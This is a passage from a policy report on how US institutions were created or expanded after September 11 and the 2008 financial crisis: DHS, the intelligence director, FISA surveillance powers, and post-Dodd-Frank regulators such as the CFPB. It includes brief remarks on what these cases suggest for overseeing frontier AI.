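The merger cannot have caused most of the decline in hours, because the Coast Guard joined the department in March 2003, near the end of the period measured. The decline followed from the Coast Guard's new work guarding ports and escorting ships after the attacks. The argument that the department mattered has to rest on what happened later, when it might have restored the lost hours. Most of the fall in rulemaking also came before the move. The Coast Guard issued an average of 3.8 safety or environmental rules a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration, 2.6 in Bush's first two years and about two a year inside the department.

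Some of the later evidence supports the critics more directly. By the department's own figures, the share of its resources devoted to missions other than homeland security fell from 40% in 2003 to 10% in 2006, though that share depends on how officials classified the work. The Coast Guard reported some recovery in hours and met certain targets. Cuéllar doubts the targets, because the one for fishing counted only boats the Coast Guard chose to board. But the Coast Guard carried out nearly half of the rescues in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, so at least one of its traditional missions remained strong.

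FEMA did much worse during Katrina. Critics had warned in 2002 that a department focused on terrorism would neglect FEMA's work on natural disasters, and the House had rejected an amendment to keep the agency independent. Afterward, Congress left FEMA in the department but gave it back some lost functions and limited the secretary's power to take them away. The merger was only part of the problem, since FEMA's leaders lacked experience and the agency had responded badly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was independent.

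Supporters of the department did not necessarily see a shift in priorities as a defect. *Making Democracy Work* (Balogh, Grisinger and Zelikow 2002), a history of federal reorganizations written during the debate, explains that reformers commonly move an agency to change its priorities. People who wanted the Coast Guard to concentrate on intruders and dangerous cargo favored the move, and those who wanted it to help boaters and fishermen opposed it. It is less clear whether Congress chose that tradeoff openly, since the law protected the Coast Guard's other missions but also gave the secretary broad power over the department's priorities.

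A similar problem could arise if Congress gave authority over frontier AI to a security department. Its leaders would probably be judged on preventing attacks, and work on consumer protection or discrimination could lose staff without anyone repealing a law.

### How the department has performed

In January 2003, before most of the agencies had moved, GAO added the creation of the department to its list of government programs at high risk of waste or mismanagement. Ten years later it narrowed the entry to the department's management, and the 2025 list still included the department's computer systems and finances. This record is good evidence that the merger was difficult, but it provides little evidence about whether the department prevented attacks, which is harder to measure.

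Officials expected some of the difficulty. American City & County's *Bush Raises The Ante* reports that David Walker, the head of GAO, expected considerable benefits over time but thought the department would cost much more than Bush had allowed for. Balogh and colleagues found that almost every new agency had trouble at first and that major reorganizations took years or decades to work. Congress first unified the armed forces in 1947, but in their account the decisive improvement came from another law almost forty years later. They also pointed to successes such as the Environmental Protection Agency, which President Nixon assembled from parts of several departments in 1970.

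Others thought the design itself was wrong. John Magaw, the first head of the TSA, called the department "a walking nightmare from the very beginning" in an investigation republished by the history website Bunk, though he had left before the department opened. The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for his book on accidents such as Three Mile Island, criticized both the department and the later intelligence reform in *The Disaster after 9/11* (2006).

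Congress combined 22 agencies into the department but left most of its own committees as they were, because legislators were unwilling to give up jurisdiction. This made the department's work harder. Balogh and colleagues had warned that reorganizations often fail when oversight and funding stay divided, as they had for FEMA, which at first reported to 20 committees. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees with some authority over the new department. The House made its homeland security committee permanent in 2005, but other committees kept much of their power over immigration, transport and the Coast Guard.

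The TSA's record is also mixed. No terrorist has destroyed an airliner that left a US airport since the agency opened, but stronger cockpit doors and more alert passengers also reduced the danger. In 2015 the press reported that undercover investigators had smuggled banned items past TSA screeners in 67 of 70 tests.

### The intelligence director

The department did not settle who should lead the intelligence agencies. Since 1947 the Director of Central Intelligence had run the CIA and nominally led the other agencies, but the Pentagon controlled about 80% of the intelligence budget. In July 2004 the 9/11 Commission recommended that Congress split the two jobs, give a new national intelligence director power over budgets, and create a national counterterrorism center.

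Bush endorsed creating an intelligence director on August 2, less than two weeks after the commission reported. On August 27 he created the NCTC by executive order, using the threat center he had set up the year before, and used another order to temporarily give the Director of Central Intelligence more power. Only Congress could create the new post with lasting powers of its own.

Duncan Hunter, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, held up the intelligence reform bill in November 2004 because he feared that commanders in the field would lose direct access to satellite intelligence. Congress met his objection by weakening the bill with a clause that required the president to protect the legal responsibilities of department heads when carrying out the law. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act became law on December 17, 2004. It gave the National Counterterrorism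 Center a statutory basis and placed it under the new director of national intelligence.

The director has more authority than Ridge had in the White House, with a statute, a staff and Senate confirmation. The director prepares the national intelligence budget, but the law limited transfers of money once Congress had approved it. Without the consent of the department concerned, the director could move less than $150 million and less than 5% of an agency's funds in a year. The Pentagon kept day-to-day control of its large intelligence agencies.

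A dispute in 2009 showed the limits of the intelligence director's authority. Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, claimed the right to choose the senior US intelligence official in each foreign country, a role that CIA station chiefs normally held. Leon Panetta, who led the CIA, told his officers to disregard the instruction. The White House sided with Panetta, and Blair left office the next year.

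The NCTC itself failed that Christmas, when a passenger tried to blow up an airliner approaching Detroit. His father had warned American diplomats about him, and other agencies had collected related clues, but nobody put them together in time. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the center was not adequately organized for its job. The law lets the NCTC analyze information and plan across agencies, but its head cannot direct operations. The center does give the government one place to combine information on terrorism, which it lacked before 2001.

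### Both bodies in 2025 and 2026

The Department of Homeland Security has gained money since 2025, mostly for a different mission from the one that led Congress to create it. A July 2025 law gave it $178 billion on top of its ordinary budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the FY2026 DHS Budget Request*. The White House's *Budget of the U.S. Government for Fiscal Year 2027* puts the figure at more than $190 billion. Much of the money was for immigration enforcement, including the president's campaign of mass deportations, and for the border wall.

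The department's ordinary funding became a political fight. Myers reports in *Washington Waves* that Trump ordered officials to find money to pay the department's employees during a partial shutdown in 2026. In late March the House debated a temporary measure to fund the whole department until May 22, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Congress set the amounts for border security operations and Immigration and Customs Enforcement at zero in *Public Law 119-86*, the department's funding law for 2026. Both had already received multiyear money in 2025, which weakened the annual funding bill as a means of control. In June the House Appropriations Committee (2026) considered a bill with $99.6 billion for the department, including $28.4 billion for disaster relief.

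The White House has also proposed to begin privatizing airport screening, which would reverse the choice Congress made in 2001.

The intelligence director's office has become smaller. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced that she would cut it by more than 40% and save over $700 million a year. Her plan removed or absorbed several specialist centers, including those that tracked foreign influence campaigns and cyber threats. Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had already proposed a law to limit the staff to 650. The director could shrink the office without Congress, but abolishing the post or the NCTC would have required a new statute. In 2026 Trump gave the intelligence director a leading role in AI policy.

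## After September 11: wider surveillance powers for existing agencies

The Department of Homeland Security did not absorb the FBI, the CIA or the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications. But within seven weeks of the attacks, the FBI and the NSA had gained far more legal power than Tom Ridge's White House office ever had. This expansion required no new agency, and some of it stayed secret for more than eleven years.

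Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) in 1978, after Senate investigators revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on American activists and politicians. Under the act as it stood before September 11, the government generally had to show a special court probable cause that a target was a foreign power or its agent to wiretap them inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The court sits in secret and usually hears only the government's side.

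### The Patriot Act

President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the attacks. The House had passed the final text 357 to 66 the day after its introduction, and the Senate had passed it 98 to 1.

FISA previously let the FBI ask the court for records from only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms, and only if it had specific facts linking the person concerned to a foreign power. Section 215 of the new law covered "any tangible things" held by anyone and dropped the need for such facts. The FBI had to say only that it wanted the items for an investigation into terrorism or spying. Recipients could not reveal the order.

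The FBI could also demand phone, bank and credit records without a court order by sending a national security letter. The old rules required specific facts here too, but the Patriot Act required only that the records be relevant to an investigation, and it let the head of an FBI field office sign the letter. The FBI made about 8,500 requests this way in 2000 and about 39,000 in 2003.

Congress loosened the requirement that FISA wiretaps be mainly for intelligence. Courts had read this requirement into the law so that prosecutors could not use the secret surveillance court to avoid the stricter rules in criminal cases. The Justice Department therefore kept intelligence agents and prosecutors apart, and confusion about the restrictions hampered the FBI's search for two of the hijackers in August 2001. After the attacks, Congress required only that foreign intelligence be "a significant purpose"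 of the wiretap. The surveillance court tried to preserve some of the separation, but in November 2002 its appeals court, in its first case, ruled for the department.

The FBI gained only one of the powers that a body in charge of frontier AI would need, the power to demand information from companies. It could not set standards for them or ban a product. But it could use its new power immediately, because it already had agents and lawyers who had worked with a weaker version of it.

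### A program outside the court

Bush had already gone further in secret. On October 4, 2001, he authorized the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without a court order when one person was in the United States and the agency had reason to link one of the parties to al-Qaeda. Under the same program, code-named Stellarwind, the NSA also began to collect bulk phone and internet records that showed who had contacted whom and when, but not what they said.

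Few people could object to the program because few knew about it. The attorney general approved it on the advice of a single Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, who argued that the president's wartime powers overrode FISA. Bush renewed it about every 45 days. The White House briefed a handful of congressional leaders, who could not discuss it with colleagues, and began briefing the surveillance court's presiding judge in January 2002. The NSA's own inspector general did not learn of the program until August 2002.

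The most effective challenge came from inside the executive branch. By March 2004 Yoo had left, and the lawyers who replaced him concluded that part of the program had no legal basis. Attorney General John Ashcroft was in the hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the program. Two White House officials went to Ashcroft's bedside but failed to get his signature. Bush renewed the program anyway and changed it only after Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign.

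The New York Times revealed the warrantless wiretaps in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the government's request. The bulk collection stayed secret much longer.

| Part of the program | Began | Moved to court orders | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls and emails to and from abroad | October 2001 | January 2007 | December 2005 |
| Phone records in bulk | October 2001 | May 2006 | June 2013 |
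| Internet records in bulk | October 2001 | July 2004 | June 2013 |

USA Today reported in May 2006 that the NSA was collecting phone records, but the government did not confirm it.

### From secret orders to statute

After the 2004 dispute, the administration moved the program under the surveillance court in stages. For phone records it used section 215, which Congress had by then amended to require that records be relevant to an investigation. The government argued that a phone company's complete call records were relevant because the NSA could not know in advance which ones it would need. The court accepted this argument in May 2006, and its interpretation of the public law stayed secret for seven years.

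Many legislators did not know about the bulk program either. In 2011, when Congress was about to renew section 215, the Justice Department prepared a classified paper on the program for members to read. The House Intelligence Committee never told the rest of the House about the paper, and dozens of the representatives who voted were newly elected.

The wiretaps fitted less easily into FISA, and Congress changed the law to accommodate them. The Protect America Act of August 2007 was a six-month measure. Its replacement, the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, contained section 702 and protected phone companies from lawsuits over their earlier cooperation.

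The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains how section 702 worked. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote procedures for choosing foreign targets abroad and for handling and searching what the agencies collected. If the surveillance court approved the procedures, the agencies could collect for up to a year without an order for each target. They could direct communications companies to help, and a company that refused the court's order could be held in contempt.

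The program could still collect Americans' messages, because a foreign target might write to an American. The FBI could then search the stored messages for a particular American's name or phone number without a warrant, and these searches have been the main dispute about section 702 ever since.

### What the checks found

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, found the first serious problems. In March 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the FBI had broken its rules on national security letters and undercounted them in reports to Congress. Agents had also sent phone companies more than 700 letters that claimed an emergency and promised legal papers, which often never came. In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies reviewed Stellarwind. Most intelligence officials they interviewed had trouble naming a counterterrorism success that the program had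 directly contributed to.

In 2009 the surveillance court learned that the NSA had been breaking the rules of its phone records program. The agency was supposed to check new records only against numbers it had reason to connect to terrorism, but fewer than 2,000 of the roughly 17,800 numbers on its alert list met that test. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the safeguards had never worked effectively. The court tightened its supervision but let the program continue in secret.

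In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents that included a court order for one company's phone records. Officials defended the surveillance by saying it had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or related activities. Under questioning from senators, the NSA's deputy director could name only one case in which the bulk phone records might have been decisive.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then examined the claims in detail. The 9/11 Commission had recommended such a board, and Congress created it within the White House in 2004 and made it a separate agency in 2007. By law it had a full-time chairman and four part-time members, who could see classified information but could only advise. It had no members between early 2008 and 2012, and its first full-time chairman took office days before the Snowden disclosures. PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil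 Liberties Oversight Board* describes it as chronically short of resources.

In January 2014 the board concluded by three votes to two that section 215 did not authorize the bulk program. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The records had arguably identified one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab, but the board thought the FBI might have found him without them. The two dissenters argued that counting foiled plots was too narrow a test, because the records could also show quickly that a foreign plot had no American connection.

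Six months later the board judged section 702 much more favorably. It found the core of the program lawful and credited it with helping to discover and disrupt specific plots. Because the same members reached opposite conclusions about the two programs, their criticism of the phone records program probably did not come from general hostility to surveillance.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court also ruled that section 215 did not authorize the bulk program. In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under section 215. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed court approval to ask for those connected to a particular number. The replacement program cost about $100 million over four years, and the board later reported that it had given the FBI new information only twice. The NSA stopped using it in 2019.

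### What happened when the powers expired

Congress attached expiry dates, or sunset clauses, to 16 provisions of the Patriot Act, so those powers would end unless legislators voted to renew them. In 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent. The other two, section 215 and roving wiretaps (which follow a person from one phone to another), lasted until 2020.

| Power | First expiry date | What happened |
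|---|---|---|
| National security letters under the looser rules | None | Still in force, though Congress banned bulk use in 2015 |
| "Significant purpose" test for wiretaps | End of 2005 | Permanent since 2006 |
| Section 215 records orders | End of 2005 | Renewed repeatedly, then replaced by the narrower pre-2001 rule in March 2020 |
| Protect America Act | February 2008 | Expired, with a replacement five months later |
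| Section 702 | End of 2012 | Renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024, then expired in June 2026 |

The sunset clauses gave Congress chances to change the law, and the 2015 reform passed because section 215 was about to expire. They were less effective at ending a power, because orders often remain valid after the law behind them expires. In 2008 a company argued that it no longer had to obey an order issued under the expired Protect America Act, but the surveillance court ruled against it, according to the Congressional Research Service.

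Section 702 shows the same effect on a larger scale. It was due to expire on April 20, 2026. The House voted 235 to 191 on April 29 to extend it to 2029, but the Senate refused on June 5 to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's newsletter article *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* By then Congress was relying on a 45-day extension. *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026) reports that a longer deal had been close. Then President Trump named Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no known national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, and Democrats withdrew their support.

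The House rejected a further short extension by 218 votes to 198. Nineteen Republicans voted against it, according to the Associated Press's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). Section 702 and the rest of its part of FISA expired on June 12. However, the surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, so the agencies could continue until March 17, 2027.

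Renewal had also failed in 2020, partly because legislators distrusted the people using the powers. That time most of the distrust came from Republicans, after an inspector general found serious errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser. Trump also threatened a veto. Neither lapse resulted from a finding that the power was no longer useful.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chair the intelligence and judiciary committees, wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio on June 6. They urged him to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to authorize surveillance during the lapse. Bush had also started Stellarwind with a presidential order, though that order was secret.

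By early December Congress was trying to settle the renewal of Section 702 before Democrats took control of both chambers in January. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) names Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, as supporters of a quick renewal. Himes had warned that a later version would be "a very different 702". One plan was to add the renewal to the annual defense bill. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* reports that more than two dozen groups objected because they wanted an open debate on requiring a warrant. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reports that the defense bill was also in doubt because of disputes over its cost and the war with Iran.

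### The oversight board after 2025

The board had lost most of its members by the time Congress debated the renewal. In January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democrats to resign. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and Trump dismissed them. That left one Republican, Beth Williams, on a board that needs three members to conduct official business.

LeBlanc and Felten sued, and in May 2025 Judge Walton, who had criticized the NSA in 2009, ruled their firing unlawful. The appeals court suspended his ruling in July. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the court reasoned that the president can generally remove officials of this rank unless a statute clearly limits that power, and that the board's statute did not. The appeal was then on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump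 v. Slaughter*.

The appeals court heard the case on November 17, 2026. The members' lawyer argued that Congress had shown its intent by moving the board out of the president's office and deleting a key clause from its law (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). Even if the judges agree, the members will probably have to show that *Slaughter* doesn't apply to a board that only gives advice.

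The board's staff published a report on section 702 in April 2026, under a policy for periods without a quorum. It supported the program and warned that the FBI might be searching the program's data for information about Americans too seldom. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes critics who refused to treat it as a real board report. When the board was full, its members published their disagreements. Three of the five wrote separate statements in the 2023 report on section 702, Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair at the time, told The Record, a news site. By 2026 the board had only one member left, so Congress had no such statements to compare.

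### Whether the powers were needed and lawful

Defenders of the wider powers cite the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, who called a house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA was monitoring the house but didn't realize that he was in the United States. Officials later argued that bulk phone records would have revealed his location. The oversight board disagreed, because the agency already knew the Yemeni number and could have looked for calls to it without collecting everyone's records.

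The case for section 702 is stronger. Officials say it has provided warnings about ransomware and helped locate the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahri, whom a US drone killed in 2022. *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports the board's figure that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefs in 2025 contained information from the program. This figure shows how widely the agencies use section 702, but not how much they would have learned by other means.

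Defenders of section 702's legality can point out that Congress has repeatedly renewed it since 2008 and that the surveillance court has reviewed it every year. The FBI's record has also improved. *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, Locke Step's essay in favor of warrants, cites an April 2022 court opinion that reported more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including searches for 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign. Nextgov reports that FBI searches for Americans, proper or not, fell from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025.

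Critics doubt these totals are complete. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* describes an unpublished court ruling, known from press reports, that criticized agencies for using filtering tools to find Americans' messages without logging the searches. The FBI says over 99% of its searches follow the rules, but that figure would not include unlogged searches.

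The 2026 lapse of section 702 has not tested whether the country needs it, because collection continued. Banner and Backbone reports that Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, testified in November that the number of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse orders.

More broadly, the critics claim that emergency powers outlast the emergency. A statute authorized a successor to Bush's October 2001 wiretapping program for almost 18 years, and most of the Patriot Act's temporary provisions became permanent. The main exception is bulk phone collection, which ended after 14 years, once a leak had let the public, the oversight board and an ordinary court examine it. If the NSA, which now has a role in testing AI models, gained secret powers over AI companies after an attack, outsiders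 might be unable to judge those powers until a leak revealed them.

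## After the 2008 financial crisis: new financial oversight bodies

The 2008 financial crisis began with losses on American home loans. Lenders had given mortgages to many people who could not repay them, and banks had packaged the loans into securities and sold them around the world. When house prices fell, nobody knew which firms would bear the losses. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, 2008, banks almost stopped lending to one another.

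Existing agencies gained emergency powers first, as they had after September 11. But Congress also created an independent regulator, which it had not done after Three Mile Island or September 11.

### The regulators in 2008

Before the crisis, four federal agencies supervised banks and savings institutions. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervised nationally chartered banks. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) divided the state-chartered banks between them, and the Fed also supervised the companies that owned banks. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), another Treasury bureau, supervised savings and loan associations, which mainly make mortgages. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulated financial markets, and the states regulated insurance.

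A lender could change its regulator by changing its charter. Countrywide, then the largest US mortgage lender, moved from the OCC to the OTS in 2007. The OTS got its funding from fees on the firms it supervised, so it had a reason to keep those firms. Two of them, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, failed in 2008. The OTS also supervised the parent company of American International Group (AIG), because the insurer owned a small savings bank. AIG had guaranteed hundreds of billions of dollars of other firms' debt.

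No agency's main job was protecting consumers in finance. In 1994 the Fed gained the power to ban unfair practices by any mortgage lender, but it did not issue broad rules until July 2008.

### Emergency powers

The Fed could act without Congress. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let it lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances", though it had not made such a loan since the 1930s. In March 2008 it used the power to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. On September 16 it agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for a stake of almost 80%.

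The Treasury needed a new law. Its three-page first draft would have provided $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets and barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected a revised bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and stock prices fell sharply. Congress passed a version with more oversight on October 3, 18 days after Lehman's failure. The Treasury then spent much of the money on shares in banks instead of mortgage assets.

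By then Congress had already created one new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), in a law President Bush signed on July 30, 2008. The FHFA supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that owned or guaranteed about half of US mortgages, and replaced a weaker office in the housing department. It had a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could dismiss only for cause. Legislators had argued about such a change since accounting scandals at the two companies in 2003 and 2004, and they agreed to it after the companies' losses in 2008. In September the FHFA took control of both companies, and it still controlled them 17 years later.

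It is debatable whether the crisis produced the FHFA. It did if the crisis began in 2007, when the mortgage market started to fail, but not if it began with Lehman's collapse.

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on July 21, 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had appointed to explain the disaster, did not report until the following January.

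| Body | What the act did |
|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Created it as an independent bureau inside the Federal Reserve System, with one director |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Created it as a council of regulators, chaired by the Treasury secretary |
| Office of Financial Research | Created it inside the Treasury to collect data for the Council |
| Office of Thrift Supervision | Abolished it and divided its work among the OCC, the FDIC and the Fed |
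| Federal Reserve | Gave it stricter supervision of the largest banks and of any other firm the Council named |
| FDIC | Let it wind up large failing financial companies as well as banks |
| SEC and CFTC | Gave them authority over most swaps, the type of contract that had ruined AIG |

The Fed probably gained the most, although many legislators blamed it for missing the crisis. Bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets had to meet stricter Fed standards and pass annual stress tests, which estimate whether a bank would survive a severe recession. The Fed could stop a bank that did poorly from paying dividends. It had advantages over a new agency because it already had examiners at the largest banks, funded itself, and was the only body that could lend without limit in a panic.

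Congress also took some power away from the Fed. It moved most of the Fed's consumer protection work to the new Bureau. It restricted the Fed's emergency loans to programs open to many firms and approved by the Treasury secretary, so the Fed could no longer rescue a single company as it had rescued AIG.

Later decisions loosened the Fed's supervision, but the Fed kept its authority. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest standards to $250 billion and let the Fed decide how to treat banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets. The Fed relaxed its rules for that group, which included Silicon Valley Bank when it collapsed in March 2023. The Fed's review attributed the collapse partly to the looser rules and weak supervision. In October 2025 the Fed announced that it would cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30% by the end of 2026.

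The Office of Financial Research has been less important. It can subpoena data from financial companies, but it cannot make them change anything, and the Treasury cut the office's staff by about a third in 2018.

### Why there is no single bank regulator

Many officials thought the country had too many bank regulators. In March 2008 Henry Paulson, Bush's Treasury secretary, proposed to replace them over time with three agencies: one for financial stability, one for the safety of individual firms and one for business conduct. The Obama administration's plan of June 2009 would have merged only the OCC and the OTS. That November, a draft bill from Senator Chris Dodd, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, would have given all federal bank supervision to one new agency and left the Fed with little beyond monetary policy.

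The agencies that stood to lose supervisory powers argued that they needed them for their other duties. Ben Bernanke, the Fed chairman, told Congress that the Fed needed the knowledge it gained from supervising banks to set interest rates and lend safely in a crisis. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks also lobbied senators. Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC, argued that an insurer had to be able to examine the banks it insured, and that a single regulator's mistakes would affect every bank.

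These were serious arguments, but the agencies also had allies. Small banks, which exist in nearly every congressional district, feared that a single national regulator would listen mainly to the largest firms. State regulators worried that banks would have less reason to keep a state charter. Dodd gave way in stages. His March 2010 bill let the Fed keep supervising the largest banks but not the small ones, and in May the Senate voted 91 to 8 to let it keep those too.

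The OTS, which had supervised several of the worst failures and had few defenders, was the only agency that closed. Congress never seriously considered merging the SEC and the CFTC, partly because different committees oversee them. The agriculture committees would have lost oversight of the CFTC, which began as a regulator of trading in farm products.

House committees had resisted the Department of Homeland Security for similar reasons in 2002 and lost. The outcomes differed largely because Bush pushed for that merger, while Obama's officials decided early that consolidating the bank regulators was not worth the fight. If a plan for AI took work away from several agencies, its chances would probably depend on how much the president wanted it.

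### Naming firms as systemically important

The Council's strongest power, meant to prevent another AIG, was to place a nonbank financial company under the Fed's supervision if the company's failure might endanger the financial system. To use it, two-thirds of the Council's ten voting members had to agree, including the Treasury secretary. Nine of the members head agencies, and the tenth is an independent insurance expert.

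Under the act, the Council may ask either whether "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability, or whether the company's size, connections or mix of activities could do so even without distress. Under guidance from 2012, the Council first looked for companies with at least $50 billion in assets that also crossed one of five other thresholds, such as $20 billion of debt. It then studied public data and information from regulators, and in a third stage asked the company for its own records. The company could demand a hearing and sue.

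| Firm | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council withdrew it after the firm sold most of its lending business |
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council withdrew it after the firm had shrunk |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council withdrew it |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Federal judge struck it down |

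MetLife, the largest US life insurer, was the only one of the four to sue. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled in its favor on three grounds. The Council had said in its guidance that it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but in MetLife's case it assumed the distress and studied only the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach. It had not adequately shown how MetLife's distress would cause large enough losses at other firms. And it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

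The government's answer on the first point was reasonable. The act refers to the effects of a company's distress and does not tell the Council to estimate how likely that distress is. Such estimates are hard to make, and AIG had looked sound to most investors until shortly before it needed rescuing. An appeals court might have settled the question, but the Trump administration and MetLife dropped the appeal in January 2018.

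GE Capital reorganized partly to escape Fed oversight, which suggests that designation can change a company's behavior, though GE also had commercial reasons to leave finance. But the Council has had no such firm on its list since October 2018. In 2019 it made designation harder by promising to weigh costs and to look at risky activities before individual companies. It reversed that guidance in 2023, under President Biden, but did not designate any firms afterward.

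The rule for large banks lasted better because it applied automatically. Any bank company above the threshold came under the stricter standards, without regulators having to vote on that firm or make a finding it could challenge. Congress would face the same choice if it wanted stricter oversight of a few AI developers. A fixed threshold, such as the computing power used to train a model, would be harder to fight in court but could become outdated. A list of named companies could change with the technology, but each listing would invite a lawsuit, and the next administration could reverse it.

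### The Bureau's single director and separate funding

The idea of a consumer regulator for finance came from Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor. In 2007 she proposed a commission to check the safety of loans, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission does for toasters. The Obama administration wanted a stand-alone agency with a five-member board. Senators seeking Republican support instead put it inside the Federal Reserve System, though the Fed cannot control its decisions. They gave it a single director with a five-year term, whom the president could remove only for cause.

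The Bureau took over consumer protection work from seven agencies. It writes rules for loans, credit cards and other financial products, and it can examine banks with more than $10 billion in assets as well as mortgage and payday lenders of any size. Congress left smaller banks to their existing examiners and exempted most car dealers. The Council can also vote by a two-thirds majority to set aside a Bureau rule that endangers the financial system, but it has never done so.

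The Bureau's funding was supposed to protect it from Congress. The director decides each quarter what amount is "reasonably necessary", and the Fed must transfer it, up to a yearly cap. *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the act set the cap at 12% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for employment costs. The cap was $598 million in 2013 and $785 million in 2024. Other financial regulators also get money from outside the annual budget, but mostly from the firms they regulate.

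Republicans opposed both features from the start. In 2011, 44 senators said they would not confirm any director until Congress replaced the post with a board and took control of the budget. The Senate did not confirm the first director, Richard Cordray, until July 2013. Lenders later challenged the funding in court, and in 2024 the Supreme Court upheld it 7–2.

The two features worked as intended only while the director wanted the Bureau to be strong. In early 2018 Mick Mulvaney, Trump's choice as acting director, requested no money for a quarter and spent the Bureau's reserves instead. Under a board, he would have needed colleagues' votes. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the large swings in the Bureau's budget may come from the funding method combined with the director's near-unilateral control of spending. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss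 the director at will, so a new administration could use both features itself.

### The cutbacks since 2025

Trump dismissed Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), at the start of February 2025 and soon made Russell Vought, his budget director, its acting head. Vought ordered the staff to stop work. *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the inspector general for both the Federal Reserve and the CFPB, found that most of the Bureau's functions ceased for about a month. A notice canceling a contract also stopped the complaint database from sending consumers' complaints to companies for more than two weeks. The staff did not find out until they returned to work in March.

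In April 2025 the Bureau tried to lay off about 87% of its workforce. The employees' union had already sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the layoffs. An appeals panel sided with the administration in August, but the full court set that ruling aside in December. Bloomberg Government's *Vought’s Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) reports that the full court returned the case to Jackson in June 2026 to review a newer plan. In July she approved an agreement that put mass layoffs on hold until the Senate confirmed a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

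Vought also stopped asking the Fed for money. The CFPB's public log, *Funds transfer requests*, lists no letter between February 8, 2025, when he declined further funds, and January 9, 2026. The act says that the transfers come from the Fed's combined earnings, and the Justice Department supported Vought by arguing that the Fed had no earnings because it had been running at a loss. On December 30, Jackson ordered the administration to keep requesting funds and wrote that the Bureau was "hanging by a thread" (Bisaha, 2025, for NPR).

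Vought complied, asking the Fed for $51.7 million, but protested that the Bureau could do its legal duties on much less (Vought, 2026, *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4*).

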